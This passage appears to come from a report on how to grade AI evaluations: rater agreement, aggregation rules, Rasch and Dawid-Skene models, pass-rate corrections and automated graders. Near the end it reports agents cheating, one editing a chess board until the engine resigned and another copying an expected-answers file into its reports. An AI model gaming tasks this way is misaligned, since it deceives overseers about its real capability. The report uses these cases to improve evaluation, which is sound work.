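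Fixing the criteria before anyone sees the output stops graders from choosing a standard that suits the result they expect. In a simulation, this means writing down beforehand how the environment will respond. For instance, a simulated office worker might hand over a password only if an email names a real colleague and gives a plausible reason. The evaluator could also set a probability and let a random number decide. The rule still reflects somebody's belief, but other people can see it, dispute it and rerun the test with a different figure. A person will still have to decide how the environment responds to plans the rule doesn't cover.

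Written criteria bring their writer's beliefs into the ratings. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked answers for a list of errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors than the scores of people who hadn't. A rubric with ten items on formatting and one on accuracy could therefore lead graders to give formatting too much weight, even when they are asked for their own overall judgement.

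Graders should rate separately before any discussion, so that a confident colleague can't spread a mistaken belief. Both the psychiatrists and the VERA-MH clinicians did this, but the two groups reached very different levels of agreement, so rating separately doesn't by itself make graders consistent. It is useful because it records what each person thought before hearing the others.

Writing the reasons before the score should make graders look at the evidence before deciding, though they may still decide first and write reasons to match. A clearer benefit is that managers can see how graders interpret the rubric. If Expert C had written a reason for each boundaries score, a manager reading the first 20 would probably have noticed that C was looking for an explicit disclaimer. The psychiatrists could then have clarified the rubric before producing more than 8,000 ratings.

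Hiring graders from varied backgrounds helps reveal the influence of their beliefs, because graders who believe different things will rate some actions differently. A team testing for power-seeking could include security professionals with no strong views about AI risk, and some people who think the risk is exaggerated. This will often lower alpha, the measure of agreement between graders, so a manager under pressure to report a high alpha has a reason to hire people who think alike.

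Planted items with known answers work only if they test for the belief in question. Hosking and colleagues' attention checks were answers to the wrong request, which graders can easily spot without checking any facts. An evaluator who wants to know whether contractors trust confident language needs to plant confident reports of failed runs and hesitant reports of successful ones. If a contractor passes 10% of failed runs with hesitant reports but 40% of those with confident ones, the difference directly measures how much the confident language sways their grading.

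The strongest check is to find out what really happens, but it works only if graders use it properly. Wen and colleagues' graders could run the programs they were checking, yet they misjudged 31.3% of them even before the extra training. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

Evaluators can't test scams on strangers, but many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails as a security exercise. With the company's permission, an evaluator could include emails written by the agent and compare the staff's responses with those contractors had simulated. If contractors expected 50% of staff to give up a password and only 5% did, the simulated results would need a large correction.

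### Should experts be trained to agree?

Jafari and colleagues argue against training experts until they agree. The psychiatrists in their study had already practised together, and the researchers think much longer discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgement. They add that discussion can reveal a correct answer only if one exists, and that settling the dispute over disclaimers would require an expert to give up a defensible view. They draw on "perspectivist" research, which treats disagreement between graders as information worth keeping. They want experts to state their approach before they start grading, and evaluators to report the ratings separately for each approach.

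Bentley and colleagues take the more traditional view that remaining disagreement is a reason to clarify the rubric. They judge an automated grader against the rating most clinicians chose. Their alpha of 0.77 shows how much agreement a project can reach this way, but not whether the clinicians had learned to recognise unsafe answers or had learned their employer's definition of one.

Training can turn one group's opinion into the official answer, and calling a disagreement "principled" can excuse a badly written rubric. To tell a disagreement about standards from a misreading, an evaluator can have each expert regrade some answers using the other's standard. If Expert A can reproduce Expert C's scores when told to require an explicit disclaimer, they read the answers the same way and disagree only about the standard, and the evaluator should report that disagreement. If A still can't reproduce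 the scores, one of the experts may have misread the answers or the rubric, and more training could help.

Many questions in capability evaluations have a factual answer, such as whether the agent installed the program, and experts who get it wrong need correcting. But whether a report is good enough to send to a client depends partly on what the client values, so reasonable experts may continue to disagree.

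Other disputes are about predictions, such as whether an office worker would believe an email or whether a depressed person would seek help after reading an answer. These questions have correct answers that nobody knows yet. Experts can answer them with probabilities, which an evaluator can publish and later compare with what people do.

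## How should conflicting ratings be turned into a result?

Even well-trained graders will disagree about some of the work, and an evaluator who wants to publish a single figure needs a rule for combining their ratings. The rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose three contractors each pass or fail the same 100 agent runs. All three pass 20 runs, exactly two pass another 10, only one passes another 30, and nobody passes the remaining 40. The same 300 verdicts give different pass rates under different rules:

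| Rule | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Average all 300 verdicts | 37% |
| Majority vote | 30% |
| A senior grader settles the 40 disputed runs | 20–60% |
| The contractors discuss the 40 disputed runs until they agree | 20–60% |

### What each rule discards

Averaging uses every rating but hides how much the graders disagreed. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 have the same average as three 3s, although in the first case one grader thought the work excellent and another thought it useless. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging their psychiatrists' scores can produce a number that reflects nobody's clinical judgement. Expert A often gave an answer a 4 for boundaries when Expert C gave it a 2, and the average of 3 matches neither expert's standard. Averaging also treats every step on the scale as the same size. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can reverse the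 apparent direction of an effect, and that more data won't fix it.

A majority vote discards the minority's view and the size of the majority. It improves on a single grader only when graders are usually right. If three graders each have an independent 80% chance of spotting a disguised failure, the majority spots it 90% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority spots it 35% of the time, less often than a single grader would.

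Adjudication replaces contractors' conflicting ratings with a senior grader's decision. It can produce more accurate results than a majority vote, with fewer ratings. Suppose two contractors are each right 80% of the time, independently, and the senior grader is right 90% of the time. The contractors agree on the right answer for 64% of items and disagree on 32%. After adjudication, 93% of the results are right, using 2.3 ratings per item on average. A majority vote of three such contractors uses 3 ratings per item and gets 90% right. But the senior grader never sees the 4% of items on which both contractors make the same mistake, and that share is larger if the contractors tend to make the same mistakes. An evaluator should therefore also send the senior grader a random sample of the items on which the contractors agreed.

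Discussion can bring out evidence that some graders missed, such as a blank file. But the graders' ratings are then no longer independent, because the final rating may depend on who argued most confidently. The evaluator should save the ratings from before the discussion and calculate agreement from those.

Adjudication seems the best of these rules for factual questions, as long as the senior grader checks the evidence. For questions about standards, it is better to report the average and the spread, because a single verdict would hide a real difference of opinion.

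### What do extra graders add?

Averaging more graders makes a score more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. Let *V* be the variance in the true quality of the work and *E* the variance of one grader's errors. The reliability of a single grader is then ρ = *V*/(*V* + *E*). Averaging *k* graders divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is *V*/(*V* + *E*/*k*), which is the same as:

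ρₖ = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

If one grader's reliability is 0.3, three graders give 0.9/1.6, or 0.56. Nine give 0.79, so it takes ten to reach 0.8.

The formula fits the psychiatrists' results. On boundaries, their least reliable factor, one psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.087. The formula predicts 0.222 for the average of three, and Jafari and colleagues reported 0.223. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 on that factor would take 42 psychiatrists. Even then, the average would be a precise measure of what psychiatrists like these three think on the whole, which may not be the right standard for a chatbot.

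The formula also assumes that graders make their errors independently. Independent errors partly cancel out in an average because some ratings are too high and others too low, but averaging does not reduce an error that all the graders share.

Adding graders helps less when they share some of the same errors. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of *r*, then *k* graders are equivalent to only *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten graders are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two. Readers can't detect this problem from the published reliability, because a shared error can look like a real difference in quality.

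### Estimating each grader's errors along with the answers

Averages and votes normally give every grader the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for labels such as "pass" and "fail" that estimates each grader's accuracy and the true labels together. Each grader *j* has a table of error rates, *C*ʲ, in which *C*ʲ(*t*, *l*) is the chance that the grader gives label *l* when the true label is *t*. If π(*t*) is the share of items whose true label is *t*, then for an item with ratings *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on:

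P(true label is *t*) ∝ π(*t*) × *C*¹(*t*, *l*₁) × *C*²(*t*, *l*₂) × …

Nobody knows the error rates or the true labels at the start. The program first guesses the labels, for example by majority vote, and uses them to estimate each grader's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probable labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

A result that accounts for each grader's error rates can differ from the majority vote. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and three graders each pass 95% of the successful ones. Two of them trust the agent's summary and pass 60% of failed runs, while the third opens the files and passes only 5%. If the first two pass a run and the third fails it, the weight for success is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.023 and the weight for failure is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.171, so the run has an 88% chance of having failed.

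This works only if the program has estimated the error rates correctly. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of AI models that check company accounts, points out that the method assumes graders make errors independently of one another, given the true label. If the two trusting graders are misled by the same summaries, their agreement makes them look accurate and the careful grader look unreliable.

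Graders must also rate some of the same items. With two graders and pass/fail labels, the votes give three independent proportions, but the method has to estimate five unknowns: the true pass rate and two error rates for each grader. Three graders who all rate the same items give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

Items with known answers help with both problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two AI graders, so it started the estimation from 400 human labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of models that handle sound and video, used the method on human annotators. Its team kept the labels fixed for a trusted subset, in which each item had five independent annotations, and used that subset to make the first estimate of each annotator's error rates.

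The Dawid–Skene method doesn't allow for some items being harder than others. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for an item's difficulty and for how easily a grader could guess the answer. The method also needs a lot of data on long scales, because a seven-point scale requires 42 error rates per grader. It also treats quality as a set of distinct classes. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival method for combining AI graders' scores, proves that if quality is really continuous, the Dawid–Skene method may never beat a plain average, however many items are graded.

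### Adjusting scores for harsh graders

For rating scales, many-facet Rasch models are usually more suitable. They come from educational testing and estimate how harsh each grader is. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply to AI output, the chance of a piece of work getting score *k* instead of *k* − 1 follows:

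log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − *s* − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the work, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, *s* is the grader's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to move up from *k* − 1 to *k*. The thresholds τₖ can differ between graders, which identifies graders who avoid the ends of the scale. One extra unit of severity divides the odds of scoring *k* rather than *k* − 1 by about 2.7. If one grader would pass 75% of borderline work, a grader one unit harsher would pass 52% of it.

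Few readers would recognise the units of these estimates, so researchers often convert them back to the original rating scale. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of language learners' essays, reports a "fair average", the score expected from a grader of average severity.

Rasch models also need contractors to grade some of the same work. Suppose contractor A grades only model X's work and gives it an average of 3.8, while contractor B grades only model Y's and gives it 3.4. X may be better, or B may be harsher. If both also grade the same 30 pieces of work and A scores them 0.5 points higher on average, then A would have given Y about 3.9, slightly more than X's 3.8. But if the gap between A's and B's scores on the same item has a standard deviation of 1 point, the 0.5-point correction has a margin of error of 0.36, so Y's lead of 0.1 is weak evidence that Y is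 better. The overlap can also be indirect. If A shares items with B, and B shares others with C, a Rasch model can compare A with C.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After adjustment for graders' leniency, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. The researchers conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient graders had scored them.

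The size of that change is puzzling. Most of the 15 graders scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh grader should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount and left the ranking much the same. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each source, after failing to estimate a single model that included source as a term. Separate models don't automatically share a zero point, so the method may have caused some of the change in ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

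A Rasch model can also reveal a faulty scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. The models agreed well on a question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. But the Rasch thresholds between answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment. The alpha did not reveal this problem, which merging some of the answers might fix.

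Standard versions of the many-facet Rasch model assume that a grader is equally harsh on everybody's work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* lists this among their unrealistic assumptions. For example, a contractor who dislikes one AI model's chatty style is harsh only on that AI model, and a single severity figure for the contractor would not correct the bias.

### More items or more graders?

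An evaluator with money for 300 ratings could get one rating for each of 300 items, or three for each of 100. For a model's average score, the answer depends on three sources of variance. With *N* items, *K* graders per item and *J* different graders in the whole project, each doing an equal share:

variance of the mean = *V*(items)/*N* + *V*(severity)/*J* + *V*(error)/(*NK*)

Suppose the variances are 60 for items, 15 for severity and 25 for other errors, on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard error of the model's average score would be:

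| Design | 3 contractors in all | 30 contractors in all |
|---|---|---|
| 300 items, 1 grader each | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 items, 3 graders each | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 30 items, 10 graders each | Not possible | 1.6 |

Adding items helps more than adding graders per item, but the total number of contractors matters most. With three contractors, differences in severity alone add 15/3 = 5 to the variance, so the standard error can't fall below 2.2 however many items they grade. When comparing two models, these differences matter much less if each contractor grades equal amounts of both models' work, because severity cancels out of the difference between the models' scores.

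Grading each item only once makes less sense when items are expensive to create. If creating an item costs *c* and grading it once costs *g*, the most efficient number of graders per item is √(*c* × *V*(error) / (*g* × *V*(items))). With the variances above, a task that costs $1,000 to create and $50 to grade should have about three graders. Whatever the costs, some items need at least two graders so that the evaluator can measure agreement.

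Studies seem to disagree about how many ratings each item needs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of translation systems were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and that as many as 100 could be worthwhile. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons of models using datasets on subjects such as toxic comments. About 1,000 ratings in total were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten graders per item.

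Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies were designed to measure. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of this research, recommends using more items to measure how often a model matches the majority view, and more graders per item to measure whether it reflects the full range of opinion. To tell whether 60% or 90% of people find a comment offensive, a study has to ask many people about that comment. Most capability evaluations measure how often a model succeeds, which is closer to what the translation study measured.

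The figure of 1,000 ratings may also be too low. The simulations behind it treated the ratings of different items as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. For toxic comments rated in batches, the number of ratings needed to compare two models' accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The simulated models also differed greatly, because the worse one was a copy of the better one with 30% of its answers changed at random. Telling apart two leading models would probably take many more ratings.

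### Correcting a pass rate for grader error

Random errors in a score out of 100 tend to cancel out, but errors in pass/fail verdicts usually don't. For example, if only 10% of the work is good, graders have nine times as many chances to accept bad work as to reject good work.

If θ is the share of work that is really good, *a* is the share of good work that graders accept, and *b* is the share of bad work they accept, the observed pass rate *p* is:

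*p* = *a*θ + *b*(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

METR's maintainers accepted 68% of human changes that their projects had already merged. If they accept 68% of good work and no bad work, an observed pass rate of 34% means that 0.34/0.68, or 50%, of the work is good. If they also accept 10% of bad work, the share of good work is (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. METR corrects its scores as if maintainers accepted no bad work, and the corrected score would be lower if they accepted any.

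Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, developed this correction for AI graders, but the arithmetic is the same for human graders. They show that uncorrected pass rates are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With *a* at 68% and *b* at 10%, the error changes direction at a true pass rate of 24%. Uncorrected rates also understate progress. With the same *a* and *b*, a model that improved from 20% to 60% would appear to have improved from 22% to 45%.

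The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the evaluator has to estimate *a* and *b* too. Suppose the 34% came from 300 pieces of work, the 68% from 47 good ones and the 10% from 50 bad ones. The margin of error is about 5 points on the raw 34% and, by the standard approximation that Lee and colleagues start from, about 16 points on the corrected 41%. Grading more of the model's work could not bring that below 13 points, so the evaluator would do better to grade more work of known quality.

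The margin of error grows quickly as graders get worse at telling good work from bad, because it is divided by *a* − *b*. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against using one set of error rates for several models. Suppose 40% of each of two models' work is good, and graders accept 68% of the good work from both. They accept 10% of the first model's bad work but 30% of the second's, because the second writes more confidently. The raw pass rates are 33% and 45%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 40% and 61%, which widens a false gap from 12 points to 21.

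Fiedler found a worse case with real data. On biology questions, an AI grader was much better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's, and a correction that used the same grader error rates for both models picked the wrong one as better, with high confidence. Contractors' error rates could vary in the same way, so an evaluator should check them separately for each model before relying on a corrected comparison.

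### What should a report state?

A reader needs to know how many people graded the work, how many graded each item, and which items the same people graded. "Three graders" could mean that all three graded everything or that they divided the work between them, and only the first shows how far they agreed. The report should give the agreement between ratings that graders made independently, and name the statistic used. EvalCards, a template for describing evaluation methods, doesn't yet include an agreement figure, and Caban proposes adding one.

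The report should also state the rule for settling disagreements, who applied it, and how many items it affected. If the evaluator corrected the scores for graders' severity or error, readers need the raw results as well. Publishing every rating, with an anonymous code for each grader, would let others try a different rule. Datasets often lack such codes or contain only the combined label.

The confidence interval should include variation between graders. A bootstrap can do this by resampling both items and graders in each repetition. If the evaluator has used error rates to correct a pass rate, each repetition should redraw those too. When *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected an AI classifier's results, it resampled 82 scientific papers 10,000 times and drew new error rates each time. With only three or four graders, resampling them gives a poor idea of how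 others would have graded, so it is better to report the pass rate from each grader's ratings separately.

All this can fit into a few lines. A report on an imaginary evaluation might read:

Twelve contractors graded 50 runs each, so that two contractors graded each of the 300 runs. Working separately, the two contractors agreed on 80% of runs (Fleiss' kappa 0.58). A senior engineer settled the 60 disagreements, rechecked a random 30 of the 240 agreed runs, and reversed the grade on two of those 30. The final pass rate was 38%, with a 95% interval of 29–47% from resampling runs and contractors.

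This implies that the contractors probably made the same mistake on about 14 of the 210 runs they agreed on and nobody rechecked.

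## When can an automated grader replace the contractors?

The imaginary evaluation above needed 690 human judgements to grade 300 runs. At $50 an hour and 15 minutes a grade, the twelve contractors' 600 grades alone would cost $7,500. An automated grader, usually an AI model that reads the rubric and the work and returns a score, could do the same job in an afternoon. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that their best automated grader used less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert people did. At that price, an evaluator could regrade years of old work whenever the rubric changed.

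Repeatability is a weaker argument for replacing the contractors. A program that counts the rows in a spreadsheet gives the same answer every time, but an AI model may not. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Scale AI's automated grader three copies of the same work, and it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175 out of 1. An AI model's standard also stays steady only while the evaluator uses the same version and instructions. If the developer withdraws that version, the evaluator will need anchor items to compare the old grader with the new one, just as with new contractors.

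### Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other

Similar average scores are not enough to justify replacing contractors with an automated grader. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared an automated grader with people on answers from a chatbot that explains policies to students. Their average scores for how well the answers stuck to the source documents were almost the same, at 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2. But the weighted kappa was only 0.40, so the two often gave different scores to the same answer. The weighted kappa for correctness was 0.14, and the automated grader also gave higher scores than people did.

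Evaluators usually measure how well people agree with each other, and accept the automated grader if it agrees with people about as well. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, had six people judge whether responses broke particular rules. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the automated grader, which the researchers considered about equal. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts and accepted its automated graders because their kappas fell within the range for pairs of experts.

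That range can be very easy to fall within. In *RECITE* (2026), which tests how well models revise eligibility criteria, weighted kappa between experts ran from 0.53 to 0.82. The automated grader passed with 0.69, but it would also have passed with 0.54. On a simpler yes/no version of the question, its kappa was only 0.29, with a very wide margin of error, and the researchers kept the 0–4 scale as their main measure.

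A small sample makes the test even easier to pass, because an imprecise measurement may miss a real difference between the grader and a person. *EUDAIMONIA* had 90 responses that two people judged. By the approximation used earlier for kappa, the 0.76 has a margin of about 0.14 either way, so the data can't show whether the automated grader is as good as a person or clearly worse.

Testing an automated grader against human graders is almost worthless when the humans barely agree with each other. The two experts who scored plans for lung cancer research had an intraclass correlation of −0.15, so a program that assigned scores at random would agree with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

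It can also reject the better grader. In the earlier example, two people agreed perfectly because both trusted an agent's reports. An automated grader that relied on the same reports would match them, and the evaluator would accept it. A grader that opened the files would grade every run correctly, but the evaluator would reject it because its kappa with each person would be 0.62.

### Stricter tests

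*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI models as graders in two steps. The first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with people's scores, and 36 models passed. Correlation can miss a model that grades more harshly or leniently than people do, so the second step compared each remaining model's kappa with the average kappa between people, 0.801, using 1,994 items, each graded by three people. Only 27 models reached the top tier.

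Four of the 27 models agreed with people noticeably more than people agreed with each other, which is possible because people make random mistakes. In the earlier example, two contractors who were each right 90% of the time agreed on only 82% of verdicts, but a perfect grader would agree with each of them 90% of the time. The four models were not especially advanced. One was Mixtral 8x22B, which scored slightly above GPT-4.5 and well above Claude Sonnet 4, so an evaluator can't choose a grader by its general ability.

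The alternative annotator test compares the automated grader with each person separately. It requires at least three people, and it leaves out one at a time to check whether that person or the automated grader comes closer to the others' ratings. If three people give a run 4, 4 and 2, and the automated grader gives it 4, the grader is closer than the third person to the other two. The test repeats this for every person and every item. To pass, the automated grader must do about as well as at least half of the people, with a small allowance for being cheaper. This prevents one erratic pair from setting the standard, but an automated grader that makes the same mistakes as the people will still pass.

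An evaluator should also check whether the grader's errors are mostly wrong passes or wrong fails. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that people had accepted, often because the answer was accurate but not specific enough, and in only 0.9% it accepted one that people had rejected. It therefore passed 62.1% of answers, while people passed 72.0%. If the same number of errors had been balanced between the two types, its pass rate would have been almost the same as theirs.

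None of these tests can find a mistake that people share with the automated grader. To find one, an evaluator needs to test the grader on work with known faults. Shi and colleagues had AI models write 603 grading programs, all of which gave full marks to a correct reference answer. They then changed the most important number in the finished work for 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs failed the altered work. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but deducted only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the wrong number was one item among many. Scale sells this kind of work and has an interest in showing that grading is hard, but anyone can repeat the exercise with their own grader.

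### What the comparisons found

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare pieces of work as their experts did. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Chance accounts for most of both figures, which makes the gap more significant than it looks. If the experts and the automated grader all split their verdicts 45%, 10% and 45%, as in the earlier illustration, chance agreement is 50.5%. Corrected for chance, agreement is then 0.31 between the grader and the experts and 0.41 between experts, so the grader's figure is about a quarter lower.

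The automated grader was also weaker at judging OpenAI's own more capable models, which is a serious fault if OpenAI might use it to track its progress. OpenAI doesn't provide automated results for all 220 public tasks, and it still recommends human experts.

| Source | What graders judged | Kappa, automated grader with people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response broke a rule | 0.71 | 0.76 |
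| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Validity of a submission | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| *RECITE* | Quality of a revision, from 0 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.53–0.82 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Whether a legal answer was correct | 0.74 (est.) | 0.88 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work was better | 0.31 (est.) | 0.41 (est.) |

The RAND study compared automated graders with people who were not experts. Dev and colleagues took four sets of work that experts had already scored, including essays and long answers about biology, and tried five ways of instructing a model to grade them. The simplest, giving the model the whole rubric at once, worked best. Its scores were closer to the experts' than those of the baseline automated graders, with an average error 9 to 25 percentage points lower. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria gave consistently worse results.

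The best automated grader matched the non-experts and sometimes beat them, though Dev and colleagues describe the human side of the comparison as a small, preliminary pilot. The result supports replacing non-experts on work like this, but it provides little evidence about whether an automated grader could replace a biologist. The report advises developers to check their automated graders against experts before using them.

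The most impressive figure comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), where an AI grader's verdicts on single criteria matched people's 96.86% of the time. The exam tests whether agents improve with experience over 120 professional tasks of five levels each. More than 50 professionals designed it, and its rubrics contain 16,125 criteria. Each criterion has one expected outcome and specifies the evidence needed to verify it. The grader, itself an AI agent, opens the submitted files to check each criterion.

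The share of levels with the right result could be lower than 96.86%. Each level has about 27 criteria, and an agent that misjudged each one independently 3.14% of the time would get all 27 right on only 42% of levels. The share of right results is likely higher than 42%, because real mistakes probably cluster and an extra mistake makes no difference to a submission that has already failed. But a model has to pass each level to reach the next, so one wrongly failed criterion could keep it from attempting the rest of the task. Agreement on whole levels would be a more useful figure.

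### Tasks with no answer key

The professionals could write such exact criteria because they knew what a correct result looked like. Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks for which nobody has such criteria in their update of 20 November 2026, and they used human judgement as the standard for those tasks.

The models' weakness at scoring philosophical arguments bears directly on replacing contractors, because scoring an argument is itself a grading job.

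*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same skill called LMCA. It has 1,461 arguments against positions in subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts rated each argument on seven dimensions, including strength and correctness, and discussed large disagreements. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts' ratings contain random errors, a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85. In August 2026 the best models were well below that, though Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach it in about a year.

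The standard is largely the judgement of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. Most had no second rater. Four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then spent seven or eight hours discussing the set. Experts agreed with each other more than with the models, which is good evidence that the models missed something the experts could see. It is weaker evidence that the experts were right, because they may share similar views about what makes an argument strong.

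On METR's other task, designing new evaluations, models produced nothing that its staff found useful, though staff did see progress. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds that METR had only a few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

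The verdict would be easier to interpret if METR's staff had also graded human designs, just as METR's study of code maintainers included human-written changes as a baseline. If the staff also rejected most designs by experienced colleagues, without knowing who had written them, the models' score of zero would be much less striking.

### Why several automated graders are not a panel of experts

An evaluator who can't afford experts may use several AI models and report how well they agree. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models from four families grade financial work and reported a kappa of 0.76. But their procedure revises or removes any criterion on which two graders, human or AI, have a kappa below 0.75. That rule partly accounts for a high kappa, and the models would agree just as well if they shared a mistaken idea of good financial work.

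Wang and colleagues included one outside check, in which real documents by professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100, compared with about 70 for three AI systems. The check covered only 20 tasks, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Models can also make the same mistake because they receive the same faulty input. Scale's automated grader once gave a perfect financial memo only half marks. The software that prepared the memo had left out the charts, but the grader still marked the items about charts as correct, while stating that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". Three models from different companies could all have done the same, agreeing perfectly about charts that none of them had received. After Shi and colleagues added a step for reading images, the memo scored 0.98.

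Taking a majority vote among models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models grade chatbots' answers to people showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. The majority vote scored 0.74, no better than the best model alone. An evaluator could identify the best model only by comparing the models' grades with people's, not from the models' agreement with each other, which ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

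### Dividing the work

Most evaluators can split the work between people and machines. In one common arrangement, used by the Continual Learning Exam, people write the rubric and a model applies it. Scale also divides the grading, using programs to check every item they can, such as whether the totals match, and a model to grade the rest from inputs an expert has verified. It seems sensible for people to keep writing the rubrics, since Wang and colleagues cite a 27% gap between model-written and expert-written rubrics on the RubricBench benchmark.

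An automated grader can also be suitable for some criteria and not others. On the answers about psychosis, the models' vote had a kappa of 0.97 with people's grades on whether the chatbot had failed to refer someone for help, but only 0.34 on whether it had embellished what the person said. An evaluator could automate the first judgement and keep paying clinicians to make the second.

In another arrangement, a model grades everything and people audit a random sample. The audit should correct the model's pass rate as well as check it. Suppose the grader from *Beyond Case Law* graded 5,000 answers and passed 62.1%, and people regraded a random 200 of the 5,000. If people passed 9.9 percentage points more of those 200 than the model did, the corrected pass rate would be 72.0%, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of 6.2 points, and matching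 the combined estimate would take about 350 human grades. The model's 5,000 grades therefore replace only about 150 human ones, and a less accurate grader would add nothing.

A model can also search every trajectory for possible cheating, so that people judge only the cases it flags. In one of Scale's tasks, an agent that was supposed to write two financial risk reports opened the file of expected answers and copied them word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed. Using a model to find such cases can save people weeks of reading. But if it flags 90% of them, reviewers will see none of the other 10% unless they also read some unflagged runs.

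These arrangements work only if people are willing to overrule the model, and there is only limited, indirect evidence on whether they are. The people who labelled agents' steps for AgentProcessBench could see three models' labels, but their final labels often differed from the models', so they didn't just copy them. However, people who relabelled some runs without seeing the models' labels matched the final labels slightly less often than the original labellers had matched each other. Some of that difference could be because the original labellers relied on the same models' labels.

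An evaluator could measure how much automated grades sway reviewers by planting wrong ones. Half of the reviewers would see a failed run with a "pass" from the model attached, and the other half would see the same run with no grade. If 40% of the first group missed the failure, compared with 20% of the second, showing the grade would have doubled the miss rate. In that case, reviewers should enter their own grade before they see the model's.

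### Grading a model that is better than its graders

A contractor who can't do a task may still be able to grade it. *Who Grades the Graders?* describes an agent that was told to beat a chess engine and edited the position on the board until the engine resigned. A program that checked only the result would have recorded a win. A contractor who had never beaten a chess engine could have read the log and seen that the engine resigned because the agent had edited the board.

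Grading quality is harder. OpenAI suggests that GDPval could eventually use a strong model's work as the baseline instead of a human professional's, so that newer models have something to beat. Experts would then compare two pieces of work that might both be better than their own. They might still spot a wrong total or a missing section, but they could prefer the weaker analysis because it was closer to how they would have done it.

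Matching people's ratings also stops being a useful goal at some point. On LMCA, a score above about 85 would suggest a model had learned to predict the experts' errors. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines whether those experts' ratings can be used to improve models' reasoning as well as test it. A model trained on them may get better at judging arguments, or only at predicting what these experts like. A higher score on arguments rated by the same people wouldn't distinguish the two.

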